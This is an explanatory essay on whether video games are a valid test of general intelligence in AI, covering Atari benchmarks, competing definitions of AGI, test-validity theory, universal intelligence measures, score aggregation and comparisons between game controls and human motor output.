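# Are video games a valid test of general intelligence?

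## What is being claimed when games are called an invalid test?

Researchers have used games to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) for as long as the field has existed. For decades they mainly used chess, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Atari console games largely replaced it in the 2010s, followed by Go, StarCraft II and the online team battle game Dota 2. Many observers took the programs' wins as steps towards general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a study of contests between people and game-playing programs, documents this extrapolation. Critics reply that a high score shows much less than that, and that what it does show depends on what the game consists of for the program playing it.

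### A game as an environment

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. AI researchers call the game an environment, meaning the world an agent (here, the playing program) acts in, which sends it observations and receives its actions. The documentation for the Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, a version for AI research, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. These make up the game's action space, the set of actions an agent can choose from at each step. The observation is a colour picture of the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The reward, which is the number the agent is trained to maximise, comes from the score, and bricks of different colours earn different amounts. An episode is one play of the game, from the opening screen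 to the loss of the fifth life.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) explains that researchers can describe many games by their hidden states, observations, rules for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. The states are called hidden because an observation rarely reveals everything about them. For example, a still image of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

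Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, gave hundreds of Atari games a common interface with at most 18 joystick actions per game. Their stated aim was to test general competency, and the collection became a standard benchmark.

One of the two kinds of program that now play these games is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to increase reward. The program starts with a policy, a rule for turning observations into actions, which at first may be no better than random button-pressing. Training then strengthens the choices that led to reward. This takes a great deal of practice, partly because reward often arrives well after the action that earned it. In the 2012 experiments, Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes on a game, then measured its score over 500 more. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system that beat a professional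 team in 2019, played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Only reward guides the process, and the results can be odd. In Atari Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing outscored their trained agents, since a player who does nothing loses no points.

A language-model agent usually hasn't had that practice. A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text, and many now accept images too. To let one play, engineers write a harness, the software that connects the model to a game. The harness passes the model each observation, supplies memory and tools, and carries out the action the model names. *Lmgame Bench*, by Hu, Huo and colleagues, lists harness design alongside the choice of games as part of building such a test. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) moves further from arcade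 games, using 126 two-player games whose rules the model reads in plain language. So a reinforcement learning agent's score reflects long practice at that one game, while a language model's score reflects what it learned elsewhere and what it works out during play.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

How much the history matters depends on the definition of general intelligence, and the debate uses at least three.

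One view defines general intelligence as performance across many environments. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed some 70 definitions and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they also expressed this definition mathematically. On this view, a large and varied set of games is an obvious test, and the worry is whether the set is varied enough.

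In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs. He defined this efficiency as how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks, allowing for how hard those tasks are to generalise to. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same Breakout score, one after an hour of play and the other after a thousand hours, the first is more intelligent. Chollet built a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this efficiency. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models have since nearly exhausted the original set. The latest successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games.

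The remaining definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the main psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, memory storage, visual processing and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score. It deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch. It scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%.

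These definitions describe different quantities, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that they can give different verdicts on the same system. The paper examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the performance definition. The choice of definition also changes how much the case against games can prove. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the crudeness of a joystick compared with a hand is not a valid objection, because they did not set out to measure manual skill. Under Chollet's definition, the number of buttons matters far less than how much practice went into the score.

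### What "invalid" means

Psychologists worked out what makes a test valid long before AI researchers needed to know. The founding text of that literature, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), distinguishes several kinds of validity by what the tester cares about. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the debate over general intelligence in machines has largely not drawn on this work.

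Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on something else that matters. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. A test has content validity when its items are drawn systematically from a defined universe of tasks. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. It becomes the issue when no outside measure or universe of tasks fully defines that property, as is the case with general intelligence.

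Bellemare and colleagues chose 50 Atari test games at random from 123 that met their conditions, such as having a single-player mode and a Wikipedia page. That gives the test respectable content validity for Atari games. But it doesn't show that Atari games are a fair sample of the tasks a generally intelligent agent should handle, or that a good score predicts performance on anything outside Atari.

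Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A Breakout score is a good measure of skill at Breakout. To call games an invalid test of general intelligence is to say that their scores do not support the conclusion that the player is generally intelligent. Messick also named three ways an interpretation can fail. A test may leave out important parts of the property it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. It may contain irrelevant easiness, which lets a test-taker score well without the property, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Or it may contain irrelevant difficulty, which lowers the score for reasons unconnected with the property, as when a poor reader fails a written science test.

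### The argument and the people who make it

With those terms in hand, the case against games runs as follows.

1. A game gives its player a small action space.
2. The player's sensory input is simple and clean.
3. The goal is stated in advance.
4. The win condition, the rule that says when a player has won or completed the game, is clear.
5. Living organisms face the opposite: bodies with many moving parts, noisy senses, goals that nobody has written down for them, and no rule that announces success.
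6. Therefore a system can reach a high score by narrow pattern recognition, matching each situation to similar ones it has met and repeating what worked, without general intelligence.

"Small" in the opening premise refers to the range of choices at each step. The number of possible sequences of choices grows quickly. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that, with 18 actions and 60 frames a second, looking one second ahead by brute force would take about 10<sup>75</sup> simulation steps.

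The conclusion also needs more than the five premises, which establish at most that games are easier than life. An easy task might still require general intelligence. Chollet addresses this gap with a thought experiment about a lookup table that stores situations together with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the nearest one. It can hardly generalise at all, yet it could "solve" any video game, because a game can generate unlimited training data, and with enough data the table always holds a near match. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill, either with data or with knowledge that engineers build in by hand, as IBM's did for Deep Blue.

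The argument depends on an unstated premise, that games are easy to practise. The stated premises matter mostly because they make practice easy. Few actions and clean pictures limit the number of different situations a system has to store, and a stated goal with a clear win condition lets a computer mark millions of attempts without a human judge. If that is right, the argument is strongest against systems that have practised a game at enormous length, and much weaker against a system that meets the game for the first time, however few buttons the game has.

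Chollet's main example was OpenAI Five, which had trained on 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. That is good evidence of brittleness, though the system won 99.4% of its online matches against people in the same public trial. Chollet was writing in 2019 about systems built for one game at a time, and he allowed that later methods might generalise better.

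Researchers raised other objections when VentureBeat asked for their views in 2022. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, pointed to the endless supply of game data and said that a program that solved chess "just got good at chess". Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence objected that games are abstract and relatively simple. Noam Brown, then at Meta, gave an example that fits Messick's irrelevant easiness. Counter-Strike, a shooting game that calls for teamwork and planning, looks hard, but simple bots have beaten people at it since the 1990s because fast reflexes and accurate aim count for so much.

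In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue that machines have beaten game after game without bringing AGI any nearer. One reason, they say, is that a game's rules stay fixed while the real world keeps changing in ways no one anticipated. They would prefer a test such as a chess match in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (2025) dismisses the Atari collection as saturated, deterministic and remote from real-world domains. "Deterministic" is a little unfair to current versions, since the Farama Foundation's default Breakout repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent has just chosen. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) grants that classical board games exercise only a very narrow range of human thinking, but recommends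 video games because they demand more.

The numbered version combines points that these critics mostly make separately. Few people on either side dispute that games have these features. Hu and colleagues list well-defined action spaces and verifiable rewards among the reasons to use games.

### Success and failure are different evidence

People often draw two inferences together from game scores. The first, "success shows generality", is that a high score shows general intelligence. In 2015 Lehman and Miikkulainen, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted a test on which human-competitive performance "implied a powerful and general AI". The second, "failure shows its absence", is that a low score shows a lack of general intelligence. In NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* (2026), an account of work by Julian Togelius and colleagues, the reasoning is that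 a novel game is a controlled and simplified environment, so an AI that cannot handle one is unlikely to cope with the real world. Results from late 2026 have made that title partly out of date.

The inference from success at games to general intelligence does not imply the inference from failure to its absence, or vice versa. The first amounts to saying that whatever plays well is general, and the second that whatever is general plays well. Chollet accepts something close to the second but rejects the first. In his view, general abilities make it possible to solve chess and many other problems, but there is no clear path from chess back to general abilities.

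The premises count mainly against the claim that success at games shows generality. If games are simpler than life, a narrow system may do well at them, and a good score proves little. The same simplicity, if anything, supports the claim that failure shows a lack of generality, because an agent that can cope with a body, noisy senses and unstated goals ought to manage a game with a few buttons and a visible score. Someone who says games are too easy to prove intelligence needs a separate argument to show that a machine's failure at a game proves nothing.

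How much a success shows also depends on how it was achieved. Lehman and Miikkulainen asked for an unannounced and diverse set of games that the program must complete efficiently, which answers much of the complaint about practice. Atari results rarely met that standard. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and held back the other 50, but the agents then trained for 5,000 episodes on each of those 50 before being scored.

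The inference from failure to a lack of general intelligence has its own weakness, because a game can be difficult in ways that are irrelevant to intelligence. Breakout does not serve the ball until the player presses fire, both at the start and after every lost life. An agent that never learns this scores nothing, however well it might have played, so many developers add code that presses the button for it.

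People can also fail for reasons like this. Bellemare and colleagues compared their agents with a beginner who had never played Atari games, averaging the beginner's scores over five episodes on each of several games. The beginner did worse than a policy that involved no skill on three of the five games in their summary of results. In Asterix, the beginner averaged 620 points, while a program that held down one action throughout averaged 650. The sample is tiny, and the researchers did not offer it as an accurate human benchmark, but nobody would conclude from it that the beginner lacked general intelligence.

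## What is the case for testing intelligence with games?

The case for games starts by defining general intelligence as performance across many environments, so no single task can measure it. The argument has a mathematical version and an informal one, which support using rather different sets of games.

### Universal intelligence

The mathematical version comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted one measure for people, dogs, chess computers and chatbots alike. They therefore assumed only that an agent acts and receives observations and rewards, as a program playing Breakout does. Their first example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. They remark that almost any game, problem or test fits the same description. Their measure is:

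Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π (pi) is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. Each μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sigma (Σ) means that the reward in each environment is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up.

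An environment's weight, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same share of a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should lean towards the simple answer, so their measure rewards it on average for doing so.

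*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for how those environments are weighted. The dispute matters for games because the choice of weights determines which skills count most.

With any reasonable weights, though, the formula supports critics who are unimpressed by victories at one game. Deep Blue would earn a lot of reward in chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best action, because that learner earns some reward almost everywhere. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue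 would be useless until engineers had reworked it. The formal argument for games therefore supports only tests that use a broad sample of them.

Nobody can calculate the formula, because being sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can tell which. The complexity K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to change the ranking of the agents, and Legg and Hutter concede that they have no elegant solution. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the measure and warned that turning it into a practical test was not straightforward.

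### From the formula to a set of games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a finite version of the formula. They also faulted the original for ignoring time, since a machine that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that answers at once. Their version replaces the set of all computable environments with a set of games and limits the time allowed to both the game and the player.

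The tester first needs a game description language, which is a notation for writing down games together with a program that turns each text into something playable. The length of the text stands in for the length of the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues then add the logarithm of the time the game takes to run:

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l is the length of the description and τ (tau) is the expected running time of one episode. Anyone with a computer can measure or estimate both. The tester then draws games at random, with a probability proportional to 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and takes the plain average of the agent's scores. No further weighting is necessary, because the draw already favours simple games. Ten games give a rough estimate and every further game improves it, so the tester can stop at any time.

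The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game and divides it between learning and evaluation. Rewards during the learning phase do not count, so the agent is free to explore. It chooses when to switch to the evaluation phase and cannot switch back. Its score is its average reward over the episodes it completes in that phase, or zero if it never switches. This arrangement prevents an agent from faking improvement by playing badly at first, which it could do if the test measured improvement directly. It also puts very different systems on one scale. A program that reasons its way through a game can skip the learning phase, while one that learns by trial and error can spend most of its time there. However, the arrangement does not account for anything a system learned before the test began, which is a serious omission for language models that may have been trained on strategy guides for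 the games.

The choice of language also matters a good deal. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. Under a rule that halves a game's probability for every extra bit, tic-tac-toe would appear far more often in a test that used Ludi. In Legg and Hutter's measure, changing the reference machine shifts lengths by at most a fixed amount, but this holds only for languages that can express any computation. The game languages Schaul and colleagues surveyed could not even express every game. They suggested running several competitions with different languages, which would spread the bias across languages but not remove it.

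Schaul and colleagues also answered the complaint that most randomly drawn games would be meaningless. Every agent fails the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent learns the trivial ones, so the interesting games determine the ranking. This is a good reply for rankings, but an agent's score still depends on the share of trivial and impossible games unless the tester corrects for it, as they suggest.

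The Stanford competition already tested programs on unfamiliar games, but it gave them the complete rules, which favours reasoning over learning, and its language for describing games was better suited to board games. In 2013 John Levine and colleagues including Schaul proposed extending the idea to arcade-style video games, which they called general video game playing. At each time step, a program would receive the current state of an unfamiliar game and choose from a list of available actions. Lehman and Miikkulainen's 2015 benchmark also called for diverse games that were not announced in advance. These proposals share the premise that designers can tune a program to any game they know about, so the test must use games unknown to the designers.

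### Why games that people make might be special

Schaul and colleagues also gave eleven reasons for preferring games to other test problems, and Togelius argued for video games again in 2016. Several of the reasons are practical. Games are cheap, many run thousands of times faster than real time, and students, funders and the public like them. These advantages explain why researchers use games, but they don't show whether a game score measures intelligence.

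Games also suit testing because their scores are usually fine-grained, so they can separate two weak players as well as two strong ones. Designers make most games for people to learn by playing, which gives them a long, smooth learning curve on which a beginner makes some progress and an expert makes much more. A test cannot distinguish between players if they all score zero or all get full marks.

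The most important reason is variety. Schaul and colleagues suggest that there are games related to "virtually every human cognitive task", including perception, communication, cooperation, planning, navigation and prediction. Different games make different demands. A chess player can see the whole position, while a Battleships player must guess where the other fleet is and remember the results. Games with opponents usually require players to predict what their opponents will do.

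This leads to an informal argument that games condense the skills human life requires. People make games for other people, and a game that exercised no ability its players cared about would bore them. The game designer Raph Koster has argued that the fun of a game comes largely from learning it. If so, designers have spent centuries collecting problems that people find worth practising and packing them into games that last a few hours each. A business game, for example, can fit years of investment decisions into an afternoon. A wide enough collection of such games would then sample human abilities quickly and cheaply. AI GameStore, a 2026 benchmark that draws on games people have made for one another, is based on this idea.

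However, this argument does not support the sampling scheme of Schaul and colleagues. Games generated as random strings in a description language have no designer, and most would interest nobody, so they lack whatever human culture has put into chess or Tetris. Human games may draw on many human skills, but there is no rule for how often each kind of game should appear in a test. If a tester picks from an app store or a console's back catalogue, the test will reflect buyers' preferences.

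### How scoring decides what is measured

Suppose a tester has settled on the games. The scores still need combining, and the method can reverse the result. Researchers often use human-normalised scores, which express a game score relative to a human reference score on the same game, so that 100% means human level. Take two agents and four games:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
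|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1000% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 257.5% | 31.6% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The arithmetic mean, which adds the four scores and divides by four, ranks A far ahead and suggests that A is more than twice as good as a person, although A plays three of the four games very badly. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, ranks B first because one very high score no longer makes up for three poor ones.

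B looks more general because it is moderately competent at every game. But the geometric mean also has faults. An agent that scores 100% on three games and zero on the fourth has a geometric mean of zero, which is lower than that of an agent that scores 1% on all four. The geometric mean also doesn't work when scores are negative, as they can be in Atari Tennis.

Legg and Hutter's formula takes a weighted sum, which behaves like an arithmetic mean, but it caps the total reward in each environment at 1. Whether the cap helps depends on what level of skill the tester sets as 1. If 1 stands for human level, A averages 0.325 and B averages 0.6, so B scores higher. If 1 stands for ten times human level, A gets about 0.26 and B gets 0.06, so A is ahead again. The tester has to decide how much superhuman skill at one game should count, because the formula doesn't determine that.

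### An Atari game as a criterion for general AI

One can avoid averaging by demanding a pass on every task. On the forecasting website Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, did this with a question that has since drawn about 1,800 forecasters. The text, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, requires a single system to meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily satisfy:

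- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous sentences
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

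Montezuma's Revenge sends the player through an underground maze of ladders, ropes, keys and traps. Researchers considered it notoriously hard because the first points come only after a long run of correct moves, so a program that presses buttons at random scores almost nothing and has little to learn from. The criterion's limit of 100 hours of play makes it stricter than a high score alone. OpenAI Five, at the rate it practised Dota 2, would use up those hours in less than six seconds.

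The limit covers only practice at the game. The question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data but does not restrict maps or walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, which are easy to find online. A language model trained on them could learn where the keys are before it starts playing. The question's author and two AI experts would vote on disputes such as whether that counts as learning the game.

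Some observers came to see the game as the main obstacle. A hobbyist's post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, said the question had been settled in spirit since 2020 and that the Atari condition was keeping it open. The community estimate was October 2027 in late October 2025, slipped to June 2028 by the middle of 2026, and was 3 September 2027 in a later Metaculus listing from 2026, with the question still unresolved. GPT-6 Astra's run at the game in September 2026 could not resolve the question by itself, because even a perfect run meets only one of the four conditions. The rules also require one integrated system that can, for example, talk about its progress as it plays, so developers cannot attach a specialist Atari program to a chatbot.

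The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives games a smaller role. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived with Astra, but neither specified a test. The society then listed the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, which included learning Atari games, conversation, employment, robotics and scientific discovery. It also noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

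### Are enjoyable games a fair sample of human tasks?

The claim that games cover virtually every human cognitive task is plausible, but Schaul and colleagues support it with examples and do not check it against a list of what people actually do. Gaps seem likely because a commercial game has to be learnable within hours, give prompt feedback and hold the attention of players who are free to quit. Much of life meets none of those conditions. Caring for a sick parent, bringing up a child or sticking with a dull but necessary job for ten years calls for judgement over long periods, with feedback that comes late or never. Schaul and colleagues also quote a definition by the game scholar Jesper Juul in which a game's consequences are optional and negotiable, as when a player who goes bankrupt can start again.

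The need for games to be enjoyable may exclude fewer activities than this suggests. Millions of people have farmed in FarmVille, and others relax by driving simulated lorries across Europe. The bigger problem is probably that the games people buy overrepresent fighting, racing and shooting, which take up a tiny share of most people's days, and underrepresent ordinary conversation and paperwork.

How much this matters depends on which tasks a test is meant to represent. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every computable environment and gives human life no special place. They wonder whether people would score very highly, since so much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. By that standard, games that people enjoy are a biased sample because they are too closely tied to human life. If the goal is AI that matches a person, games may instead be biased because they don't resemble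 human life closely enough.

Defenders can also reply that a test need not resemble what it predicts. Completing patterns of simple shapes, the task in Raven's progressive matrices, looks nothing like school or work, yet Legg and Hutter describe the matrices as among the best available measures of general mental ability. This argument is strong for people, because psychologists have compared many people's scores across many kinds of task, but applying it to machines requires new evidence. Legg and Hutter observe that mental arithmetic and memory, once treated as hallmarks of a good mind in intelligence tests, are trivial for a computer and are no evidence of its intelligence.

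## How do a game's controls compare with an animal's body?

The case against games starts from the premise that a player has only a small action space. Testing this premise is partly a matter of counting possible actions, but the counts for different games differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and the count for an animal's body depends on choices made by the person counting.

### How many actions a game offers

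The Atari 2600's joystick has nine positions, three on each of two axes. The player can press the fire button or not in each position, which gives the 18 actions of the Atari collection (*CALE*, 2024). Breakout needs only four of them.

Such numbers are easier to compare in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so a choice among 18 actions carries 4.17 bits. According to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), an agent in the Atari software can act up to 60 times a second, once per frame, though researchers usually make it hold each choice for four frames. That leaves 15 choices, or about 62 bits, per second.

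Dota 2 offers far more actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the program OpenAI Five chose a basic command, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and then chose which of the next four frames to act on, which of 189 units to target and which point on a grid of 81 to aim at. With at most 30 basic commands, that makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Many were unavailable at any given moment, for instance because a spell was still recharging. In two games against the professional team OG, the average number of available actions ranged from about 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the character, or 13 to 16 bits per choice.

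These figures reflect OpenAI's interface as much as the game itself. A person can aim a mouse at any point on the screen, while OpenAI Five had to choose from a coarse grid of positions. Its engineers also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy, so the program never had to make them.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player commands a whole army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. At each step, AlphaStar chose one of several hundred types of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and when to act next. The paper puts the number of possible choices at about 10<sup>26</sup> per step, which is 86 bits. Much of that comes from the fact that players can give an order to any subset of their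 units, since a player with 50 units can choose among more than a million billion subsets.

Players of StarCraft and most other modern computer games use a keyboard and mouse. A click on a standard high-definition screen is a choice among about two million pixels, or 21 bits. Some tests for AI remove this freedom. AI GameStore, for example, accepts only key presses.

Atari games have simple controls, but StarCraft does not. Critics can still argue that StarCraft's controls are limited compared with an animal's body.

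### Counting muscles and joints

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MyoChallenge 2025*, describe detailed computer models of parts of the human body, built for a competition in controlling simulated muscles. The models have these numbers of muscles and degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move:

| Part of the body | Degrees of freedom | Muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 23 | 39 |
| One arm with its hand | 27 | 63 |
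| Both legs | 28 | 80 |
| Trunk | 18 | 210 |

The models split some broad muscles into several units, so their counts don't match anatomical ones. Anatomists count more than 600 skeletal muscles in the body, and Paradromics, a brain-implant company, puts the body's degrees of freedom at over 200. Even a small movement, such as rotating an object in the hand without dropping it, takes more than 35 muscles, according to *MyoChallenge*, in which Caggiano, Durandau and colleagues describe an earlier round of the competition. The nervous system has finer control than these muscle counts suggest, because each motor neuron, a nerve cell that makes muscle contract, drives only some of the fibres in a muscle.

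If each muscle could only be on or off, the 290 muscles of the legs and trunk would allow 290 bits of choice at each moment, compared with 86 in StarCraft. The hand would allow 39. But muscle force varies continuously and has no natural number of levels, so the comparison depends on how many levels one chooses to count. With ten levels per muscle, the hand's figure rises to 130 bits, and with a thousand it rises to almost 390.

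An octopus arm is even harder to compare with a game's controls. It has no bones or joints and can bend at any point along its length, so it has no definite number of degrees of freedom. The millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and moves with about 95 body-wall muscle cells. That gives it many more separate outputs than a joystick, yet nobody regards the worm as more intelligent than a person playing Breakout. A large action space is therefore not enough for general intelligence, though it may contribute to it.

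### Most movements use few of the possibilities

A person can reach for a cup with the elbow high or low and the wrist bent or straight, and each posture allows many combinations of muscle tension. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how the nervous system picks one of the many movements that would work, a question known as the degrees-of-freedom problem.

One proposal is that the nervous system moves joints or muscles together in groups, called synergies, so it can adjust a few combinations instead of controlling each part separately. If so, the number of independent variables that account for most of what a body does, called its effective dimension, will be far below its degrees of freedom.

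In 1998 Marco Santello and colleagues asked people to shape a hand as if to grasp each of 57 objects, without touching anything, and measured 15 of its joint angles. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the mixture of joint angles that explains the most variation between hand shapes, then the mixture that explains the most of what remains, and so on. According to *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation*, two components explained more than 80% of the variation in the 15 angles. The most important one mainly described finger joints bending and straightening together. On this evidence, the shape of a grasping hand varies mainly along two dimensions, about as many as a joystick has axes.

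The result depends on the task, however. Santello's group used imagined objects because a real object pushes the fingers into shape on contact, which would have obscured the shape the brain had planned. *Neural bases of hand synergies* reports that later work with real objects confirmed the main findings. But *Postural Hand Synergies during Environmental Constraint Exploitation*, which studied people who used the surroundings to help them grasp, found that the minor components mattered more during contact. In that study, the first component explained at most 54% of the variation.

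Hand movements also take more dimensions to describe when the grasps are more varied. *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality* studied grasps that varied in the object's shape and size and in the hand's position relative to it. Two components explained 79% of the variation within each person, and four explained 93%. When the researchers pooled all their participants, two components explained less than 65%. Other groups had reported about 99% for grasping cylinders and columns alone. In *Analysis of Hand and Wrist Postural Synergies in Tolerance Grasping*, four components explained 80% of the variation in 15 hand joints, but the researchers needed six when they added the wrist. A laboratory can sample only a little of what hands do, so such studies may underestimate the number of dimensions.

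A statistical pattern in how the hand's joints move together also doesn't show how the brain produces that pattern. According to *Kinematic synergies of hand grasps*, researchers often accept synergies as the basis of motor control even though some experimental data do not support the idea. The last few per cent of the variation in hand movement may also matter more than its size suggests, since moving a fingertip slightly can decide whether a key turns in a lock.

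Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, raise a similar worry about brain recordings. Neuroscientists often find that two or three dimensions summarise the activity of large numbers of neurons in areas that guide behaviour. But the animals in these experiments usually repeat one very simple task, such as pushing a lever in a few directions, and Zheng and Meister point out that the recorded activity can hardly be more complex than the behaviour.

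### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, also estimated that people express about 10 bits of information per second through everything they do with their bodies.

Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry nearly five bits and the rate would be almost 48 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, by saying that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Choosing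 one of 1,000 equally likely strings takes about ten bits.

Their general formula is:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions A, or how uncertain an observer would be about what the person will do next. It equals −Σ p(a) log<sub>2</sub> p(a), where p(a) is the probability of each action. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero for a perfect copyist, because the manuscript determines every keystroke. The task also sets which differences between actions count. Zheng and Meister treat a millisecond's delay in striking a key as noise because it doesn't change the text. Without a task, the entropy would have no definite value, because it would be higher if movements were measured in microns than in centimetres.

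The formula distinguishes the capacity of a game's controls from what a player expresses. Suppose someone presses the Atari's controls at random 15 times a second, choosing all 18 actions equally often. The entropy H(A) reaches the full 62 bits per second, but knowing the context does not help predict the actions, so H(A|C) is also 62 and the difference is zero. A good player sends fewer bits through the joystick, because many moves are obvious or make no difference, but the moves that matter depend on what is happening in the game, so the difference is above zero.

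Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for many activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving quickly between targets in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
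| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The highest figures are several times the lowest. Zheng and Meister say the true rate for speech is lower, because the figure does not account for all the redundancy in language. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives only 3 to 4 bits per second for the deliberate control of attention and thought. Xie and Alanwar (2026) reviewed estimates of this kind in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and considered them accurate to about an order of magnitude. "About 10" is best read as equally approximate.

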